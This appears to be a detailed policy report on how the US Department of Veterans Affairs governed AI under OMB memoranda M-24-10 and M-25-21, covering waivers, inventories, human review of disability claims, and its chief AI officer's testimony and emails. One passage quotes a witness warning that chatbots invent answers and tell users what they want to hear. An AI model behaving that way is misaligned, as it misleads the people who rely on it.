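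As of September 2024, VA had issued no waivers and had developed no criteria of its own for granting them. OMB did not require such criteria, and VA could apply OMB's two grounds for a waiver without them. But "unacceptable impediment" and "critical operations" can both be read broadly, and a few worked examples, like those VA had written for its risk categories, would have made it easier to refuse a weak request.

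If neither exception applied, VA had to stop using the AI until it complied. Worthington said VA could enforce this by denying the system authority to operate or by blocking its connection at the edge of VA's network. A block works well against an outside service such as a web chatbot but may do little about software already running inside a hospital. Denying authority to operate goes further than M-24-10 required, because the memorandum covered only a system's AI functions. Denying it over a faulty AI feature in a scanner could take the whole scanner out of service.

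The plan was also imprecise about who would choose among the three outcomes. Reviewers were to decide whether a use needed an extension, a waiver or removal, although only the CAIO could grant a waiver. They were also to weigh the benefits and risks of removing an active system. That is sensible in a hospital, but M-24-10 required a formal exception to keep a non-compliant system running, even if the balance of benefits and risks favored keeping it.

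M-25-21 kept the two grounds for a waiver but does not provide for extensions. Agencies instead had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

### What the inventories show about compliance

OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) required agencies to report their determinations, extensions and waivers. OMB's first count, in December 2024, found 227 safety- or rights-impacting uses across agencies, 206 of them with extensions, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. VA accounted for 145 of the 227. Even if all 82 uses at other agencies had extensions, at least 124 of VA's did too. At least 85% of VA's covered AI stayed in use or development with extra time to comply.

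A single missing practice was enough to require an extension, so those uses could still have had other safeguards. By 16 December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. VA had nearly two thirds of the covered uses, so the government-wide figures could not have been that high unless most of VA's uses had each. Agencies still sought extensions most often for practices that included independent evaluation and mitigating new risks.

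The CIO Council wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", but OMB had granted them in 206 out of 227 cases. None of VA's extensions would have run beyond December 2025, but OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025 and set the new deadline. VA could therefore have had 16 months in all to document the safeguards for a tool that missed the original date, and the new list of required safeguards was shorter.

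According to Oliverio, the 2025 inventory has entries on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safes and appeals, but only for high-impact AI already deployed. VA had deployed 138 AI uses in total, so at least 77 of its 215 high-impact uses had no such entries. Some entries give test results or performance figures, while others give only basic descriptions of the tool and the rules that apply to it. GAO officials told Military Times that an independent third party should be able to follow the paper trail, which would not be possible with only a basic description.

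The inventory does not give reasons for the 72 retired uses. VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that VA discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance. VA may have retired some of the 72 for this reason, but others may have been abandoned prototypes, expired contracts or tools that VA replaced with better ones, so the number does not measure how often VA enforced the rules. Because VA published the inventory before the April 2026 deadline, readers also cannot tell from it whether every deployed high-impact use met the practices in time.

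VA's 2025 compliance plan changed little on these points. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reported that VA was one of four agencies that confirmed they had found no AI use that needed a waiver, and that no agency said it had granted one. The absence of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because the plans were due in September 2025, six months before the new practices became mandatory. VA also named nearly the same obstacle as in 2024, difficulty getting authoritative data.

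VA's 2025 documents were clearer than its 2024 plan about who could stop an AI system. The CAIO would have authority to suspend or terminate AI that lacked the minimum safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025). The 2024 plan had left the choice to "VA" in one passage and to its reviewers in another. Worthington announced his departure on 12 March 2026, 22 days before the deadline, and the authority passed to Kimberly McManus as acting CAIO just as VA had to start using it.

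### Human oversight of disability claims

Both memoranda call for human oversight, but neither specifies how many people it takes. This became an issue at a House subcommittee hearing chaired by Rep. Tom Barrett (2026) on 13 July 2026. The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of VA that decides disability claims, had 600,000 claims pending, and 80% of them were still in evidence gathering, which VA was using AI to speed up.

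Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, making it harder to keep a person involved in each decision. She also said the new tools often produced incorrect information that examiners had to correct, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, replied that a trained employee, not AI or automation, decided every disability claim.

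Orifici's answer establishes who makes the decision, but not whether that person has time to check the evidence. VA estimated that its tool for filling in toxic-exposure forms had saved 54,581 hours over 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes per form. If VA's reported accuracy of 98.12% is the share of forms without an error, about 3,400 forms contained one. An examiner can catch these errors only by checking the records, which uses up some of the 18 minutes. An examiner under pressure to meet production targets may skip that check, and the human decision then offers little protection against the tool's mistakes.

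Recent experience with automation supports the concern. In April 2026, OIG reported that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters had left out findings in the veteran's favor and summarized the evidence incompletely. These were not disability compensation claims, and the automation may not have met OMB's definition of AI, which excludes systems that only follow human-written rules. But omissions like these are also hard for a hurried reviewer to notice.

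Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, was optimistic about some of VA's AI, including a model that detects fraudulent changes to veterans' bank details. But he warned that rapid deployment without attention to governance had already had unintended consequences. VA had implemented 28 of the 43 recommendations that GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021 (GAO, 2026). Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Military Times that VA should recheck its tools' accuracy after a month, six months and a year. M-24-10 would have required the yearly check, but M-25-21 lets VA choose the interval.

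Veterans can still appeal a decision they think is wrong, and M-25-21 allows VA to use its existing appeals process for decisions made with AI. But because OMB no longer requires a separate notice when AI contributes to a denial, a veteran may not know that software filled in part of the evidence, or know to check it.

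## What Worthington said about speed and safeguards

Before M-24-10 existed, members of Congress were asking VA whether it told veterans about its use of AI. Worthington answered them at two House hearings in early 2024 and at another in September 2025. Between the 2024 and 2025 hearings, he gave an interview about his role and wrote internal emails about the change in OMB's rules.

### The "measured approach" of early 2024

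The first hearing, on 29 January 2024, examined how VA was using AI and what this meant for the privacy of veterans' data. In the transcript, *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), Worthington introduces himself as chief AI officer, two weeks before the hearing at which GovCIO reported the title as new. He said AI needed "proper controls, oversight and security" and that VA was taking "a measured approach" as it began to use AI more widely. He used almost the same words before the health subcommittee on 15 February.

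Worthington cited the six principles of VA's July 2023 Trustworthy AI framework as evidence of control. They require AI to have a clear purpose, work safely, protect data, treat people fairly and be explainable, and they require someone to monitor it and be accountable for it. But VA was still building the system for applying them. Rep. Matt Rosendale, who chaired the January hearing, asked who made the final decision on an AI project. Worthington replied that governance was in its "early stages" and that VA was still setting up the council OMB wanted. Rosendale then asked whether anyone had ever rejected an AI use case, and Worthington had no answer ready.

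Rosendale returned to the question in February but changed it to ask about veterans refusing AI, and Worthington knew of no examples. Worthington therefore never told either hearing whether VA's reviewers had stopped a project. The reviewers may have improved weak projects instead of rejecting them, and Worthington's colleague Gil Alterovitz, who led VHA's National AI Institute, described sending projects back for more work. Still, one rejected proposal would have been better evidence of a measured approach than a list of principles.

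Rosendale pressed hardest on notice and consent. A VHA privacy official had confirmed in January that VA gave patients no specific notice when AI analyzed their information. In February, Rosendale called this "dangerous" and "dishonest", according to *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024). Worthington replied that VA was working with its ethicists but had no date for a notice procedure. He expected to base disclosure on the AI use case inventory, which he admitted was too technical for most patients. He pointed out that much of the AI in use came inside medical devices that the FDA had already approved, so the ethicists would have to decide where existing disclosure rules were enough.

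At the January hearing, Rep. Keith Self had complained that canceling a contract was too weak a penalty for companies that misused veterans' data. Worthington's written testimony for February, *Statement of Charles Worthington* (Worthington, 2024), listed other penalties: withholding payment, sanctions under health privacy law, and referral to OIG or the Justice Department. VA's contracts allowed vendors to use the data only for the purpose for which they had received it.

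Worthington placed VA's progress "right in the middle of the pack" among health systems. He said VA wanted to understand how to monitor the tools' safety before deploying them more broadly. When the health subcommittee's chair, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, asked whether VA would publish performance indicators for its AI strategy, he called it an excellent suggestion and said VA would update the strategy in the coming year.

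### The October 2024 interview

In the Nextgov/FCW interview *VA's head of AI sees his role as a 'bridge'*, Worthington said he expected AI to become an ordinary part of most software within ten years. Until then, he said, chief AI officers had to act as a "bridge" by updating how the government manages technology to deal with what is different about AI. He thought the main task for the next year or two was to work out how to apply AI safely and which policies had to change.

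Worthington preferred to start with a problem and then look for the right technology. For example, VA had begun testing ambient scribes to reduce burnout among clinicians. He also thought the debate about the AI workforce focused too much on technical experts and too little on teaching ordinary staff what the tools could and could not do. His AI team had only about five full-time employees.

This position was cautious, but it already included an argument for moving quickly. If the software VA bought was going to include AI anyway, VA could not avoid the risks by declining to start AI projects. It would need rules and trained staff by the time the products arrived.

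### The emails of early 2025

Emails that VA released under a freedom of information request show how Worthington responded when the White House changed its AI policy. In one thread, *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders* (Worthington, 2025), he asked superiors to approve a message to the AI Governance Council. The record is partial because VA blacked out many passages, including most of his recommendations. He also often wrote to people whose approval he needed, so he had a reason to stress his agreement with the new policy.

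President Trump ordered the revision of M-24-10 on 23 January. Two days later, Worthington drafted a note telling the council that he looked forward to furthering VA's "safe and effective use" of AI. On 12 February he was still waiting for permission to send it. That day he cited the Vice President's recent remarks on AI and wrote that VA's AI practitioners should get the message that "they should not slow down". Some uncertainty was understandable, because a member of VA's governance staff had written on 6 February that OMB had paused implementation of M-24-10 but that some governance work could and should continue.

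On 26 February, Worthington attended a small meeting at which OMB asked selected CAIOs for feedback on the coming policy. VA redacted his account of the discussion, so it is unclear whether he argued for fewer safeguards, more, or neither.

The day after OMB issued M-25-21, Worthington emailed several colleagues his first reading of it. He wrote that it kept many of the old requirements in "slimmed down" form and that its overall message was to "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". He thought this was consistent with VA's existing work, except that VA might need to put more resources into it. The email is probably the best evidence of his own view, because he sent it for information and was not seeking approval.

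On 10 April, when he was seeking approval, he was more enthusiastic. He welcomed M-25-21's emphasis on "action and results, not studies and analysis" and called it "totally in line" with where VA should head on AI. The accompanying draft for the council still listed continuous monitoring and human review. On 22 April, he summed up the policy as "aggressive in seizing AI opportunity" while applying "common sense safeguards" in VA's most sensitive areas, such as health care and benefit decisions.

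"Common sense" is a loose description of the safeguards. M-25-21 required seven specific practices for high-impact AI, and several of them, such as impact assessments and testing before deployment, are the kind of study and analysis that Worthington's earlier email seemed to play down. He may only have meant that VA had spent too long on paperwork, but a council member who read the phrase without the memorandum could have thought the safeguards were a matter of judgment.

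### The September 2025 hearing

Worthington took the same message to Congress on 15 September 2025. According to the transcript, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025), he said VA would "aggressively deploy" AI while keeping strong controls on security, privacy and effectiveness. He listed five priorities:

1. Expanding AI across the workforce.
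2. Redesigning important workflows around AI and automation.
3. Investing in data and infrastructure for the most promising uses.
4. Preparing the workforce for AI.
5. Running transparent and effective governance.

His written statement was milder. It described VA as "working rapidly" and did not include the word "aggressively". The third priority it listed was investment in the most promising AI projects, with no mention of data or infrastructure.

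#### His examples of benefit

Worthington cited results from two AI tools to support the case for speed. VA GPT had more than 85,000 users, who reported saving an average of 2.5 hours a week. More than 2,000 software developers were using an AI coding tool and reported saving over eight hours a week. The time savings are users' own estimates, and VA did not say how many people answered the surveys. The estimates also leave out any time colleagues spent correcting mistakes.

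The clinical examples have firmer evidence behind them, but Worthington overstated some of it. He wrote that VA's Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), which flags patients at risk of overdose or suicide, had led teams to review the care of 28,700 veterans in a year, "decreasing mortality in high-risk patients by 22 percent". In its AI strategy three weeks later, VA wrote only that the tool's introduction was "associated with" a decrease of that size.

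He also said AI-assisted colonoscopy had raised the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, by 21%. According to the strategy, the odds of detection rose by 21%, while the rate itself rose by about four percentage points. That is still a useful gain, but the percentage increase in odds is always larger than the percentage increase in the corresponding rate.

#### GAO's warnings

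Carol Harris, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, testified beside him. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025) listed five difficulties that VA had reported with generative AI: complying with federal policy, finding money and computing resources, buying tools, hiring and training staff, and securing sensitive data. Harris recommended GAO's accountability framework, a set of 31 practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO also had 26 open recommendations on VA's management of IT, in addition to the one on its AI inventory.

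Worthington largely agreed about the difficulties. In his own testimony, he named complicated systems, security rules, cost and retaining AI experts. He had told Congress in February 2024 that many health technology companies were unfamiliar with the federal security program for cloud services. Harris now cited that program as a cause of delays in buying AI.

Harris reported that VA's AI use cases rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024, while Worthington spoke of an increase of nearly 100. Her 2023 figure probably covers only operational uses, since VA's full inventory that year had more than 100 entries. If so, the total grew much less than her figures suggest.

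#### Data privacy and notice

Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's chair, asked how VA made sure that vendors did not reuse veterans' data. Worthington replied that there was no "second set of rules" for AI. Every system needed an ATO before it could handle veterans' data, contracts allowed vendors to use the data only for the agreed purpose, and VA used only versions of large language models that met government security standards. His answer was solid on security, but an ATO concerns data protection, and a secure system can still give a doctor bad advice.

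Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat, asked about six VA employees whom she linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. Worthington said he had come across several of them and was "not exactly clear" about their relationship to DOGE, but that some had at times been introduced as part of it. In an April email, he had called one of the six, Sahil Lavingia, "our DOGE engineering representative". He told Budzinski that he did not know whether the employees had seen patient records, and that, as far as he understood, all VA employees followed the department's security procedures.

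Budzinski also asked how VA told veterans about AI they did not interact with directly, such as tools for benefit decisions. Worthington again pointed to the inventory and the AI strategy. His answer had hardly changed in the nineteen months since Rosendale's challenge, although VA now planned to ask patients for consent before using the ambient scribe.

Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, proposed that veterans be able to see which parts of their care came from an AI model, an academic paper or a clinician's judgment. He compared this to the nutrition label on food. It would require more than an inventory, which lists the tools VA uses but not which ones influenced a particular patient's treatment. Worthington did not respond to the proposal.

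#### Bias, accuracy and human review

Rep. Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick asked how VA kept bias out of its AI. Worthington said OMB required testing before deployment to make sure a model performed well across demographic groups, and monitoring afterward. This describes M-24-10 better than M-25-21, which no longer has a separate requirement to assess disparities between groups. When she asked how VA was doing it, he said the owners of AI use cases had committed to meeting OMB's standards, but he gave no test results.

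Harris answered the same concern by calling for more privacy officers, which VA had told GAO it needed. She noted that 72% of VHA's AI uses could affect people's rights or safety.

On accuracy, Worthington told Budzinski that each use case had a documented owner VHA could follow up with. He added that VA's health system was "particularly well designed" to monitor accuracy problems because it already did so for other kinds of care. Four months later, OIG warned that VHA had no formal way to track the risks of generative AI. His confidence was reasonable for medical devices, which hospitals have long monitored, but not for chat tools.

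Evan Carey, the acting director of the National AI Institute, answered the questions about human review. He said VA clinicians controlled veterans' care, and that when the REACH VET model flagged someone at risk of suicide, a person reviewed the information and decided whether to make contact. Budzinski asked for a commitment that VA would never replace mental health crisis staff with AI, but Carey said only that he knew of no such plans. Worthington spoke more generally, saying AI could help people act on more information than they could handle manually.

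#### Readiness and workforce

The sharpest disagreement was over whether VA was ready for AI. Rep. Morgan Luttrell said its 172 facilities were "172 different silos" and that some had told him they lacked the infrastructure for AI. He asked whether VA should fix communication between them first. Worthington replied, "In my personal opinion, we cannot wait, because AI is here ..." He said more and more of the products VA bought would contain AI, so VA needed standard tools that every site could use.

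Worthington had made the same prediction in his 2024 interview. The prediction is a good argument for preparing rules and infrastructure early, but a weaker one for expanding VA's own AI projects at the same speed, since VA can choose when to start those. Sid Ghatak, an adviser to an AI industry association, said that technology projects fail mainly because of poor data and that large organizations rarely know what data they have or what it means, which is a reason to do the groundwork first. When Luttrell raised a similar concern, Worthington said that VA's health data was already fairly consolidated and that REACH VET drew on a central data warehouse.

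Ghatak also warned that chatbots can invent answers and tell users what they want to hear. Worthington did not reply to this, although VA had just given every employee access to a chatbot.

The other obstacle was staffing. Budzinski said VA's IT office planned to cut at least 20% of its workforce. Harris called the lack of a permanent chief information officer "hugely problematic" and said VA could not judge what skills it needed because it did not know which ones it had. Worthington said VA had the resources for the AI that mattered most, but described "a tough environment" in which every project competed for money. He hoped to bring in experts through federal fellowships.

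He had been more direct in private. In February 2025, when VA was removing probationary employees, he forwarded written justifications for keeping seven of them. One of the employees was leading a pilot that aimed to finish 75% of disability claims within seven days, when the average wait was 146 days. According to the justification, the pilot would stop if that employee left, until VA could hire someone with similar skills. FedScoop's *VA leader eyes 'aggressive deployment' of AI as watchdog warns of challenges* reported that Worthington told lawmakers recruiting and keeping AI talent remained difficult, but he did not tell them that job cuts had threatened his own projects.

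### The October 2025 strategy

The Department of Veterans Affairs published its new AI strategy in October 2025, with nearly the same five priorities. Governance and trust came fifth, after wider access to tools, redesigned workflows, infrastructure and training. Most of the document is about adoption, and it ends with the sentence "Now is the time to accelerate," though the order of the priorities does not prove that VA cared least about governance.

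VA described a "dual-track approach" in which early experiments would show what it should later standardize. It would give new products an initial ATO within 60 days so that pilots could start sooner. That deadline could weaken a review that Worthington had offered Congress as protection for veterans' data. A faster review can be as thorough if VA removes only waiting time, but VA did not explain which steps it had shortened.

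The governance section did commit VA to bringing all its high-impact AI up to OMB's standards, setting up governance in VHA's regional networks to ensure clinical safety, and keeping its public inventory current. VA also wanted governance that "reduces bureaucracy and empowers VA experts", in keeping with M-25-21's instruction to move decisions to lower levels. As evidence on trust, VA reported that 71% of 75 veterans had no fears about the ambient scribe, but this was a small group asked about one tool, for which VA seeks consent.

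The strategy can confuse readers because VA used "high-impact" in two senses. In the title, it means AI that brings large benefits, while in the governance section it is OMB's term for AI that needs extra safeguards. GovCIO Media's *VA Focuses on High-Impact Use Cases in AI Strategy Update* conflated the two. Many uses fit both descriptions, but readers who know OMB's definition may take a promise to adopt more high-impact AI as a promise to adopt more AI that needs extra safeguards.

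VA partly delivered the performance indicators that Worthington had welcomed in 2024. It set several targets for adoption, including ten more AI uses on its data platforms in fiscal year 2026 and a generative AI course for every employee who works on a computer. Its only numerical target for governance was full compliance for high-impact AI. It set none for errors, patient harm or veterans' trust.

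### From 2024 to 2025

Much of what Worthington said stayed the same. In both years, he said that AI should help staff rather than replace them, that VA's security rules applied to AI as to any other software, and that the inventory was the main way to inform the public. In his opening statement at each hearing, he described the benefits of AI and promised controls.

In 2024, VA was moving slowly as a safeguard, so that it could learn to monitor AI tools before using them widely. By September 2025, it planned instead to deploy AI quickly and apply controls as it went. Fairness also became less prominent. It was one of the six principles Worthington recited in 2024, but in 2025 he discussed it only when lawmakers asked, and VA did not mention bias or fairness in its strategy.

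The timing suggests that the change in Worthington's wording came from the White House. In March 2025, he told a colleague that "this administration will be aggressively seeking ways to use AI". He used the word "aggressive" to summarize OMB's policy in April and to describe VA's own plans in September. He needed approval even for a message to his own council, and executive branch witnesses normally clear their written testimony with OMB. But the "measured approach" he described in 2024 had matched the previous administration's policy just as closely, so it isn't safe to assume that the 2024 wording was his real opinion and the 2025 wording was imposed.

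But he was also expressing his own views. He had expected AI to spread through ordinary software before the administration changed, and he told Luttrell, as a personal opinion, that VA could not wait. He also had more evidence by then, since VA GPT had grown from a pilot into a tool for the whole department. The new policy probably explains most of the change in tone, and his existing views made it easy for him to adopt. He does not object to the removal of a safeguard in any of the unredacted emails, though he may have objected in the passages that VA blacked out.
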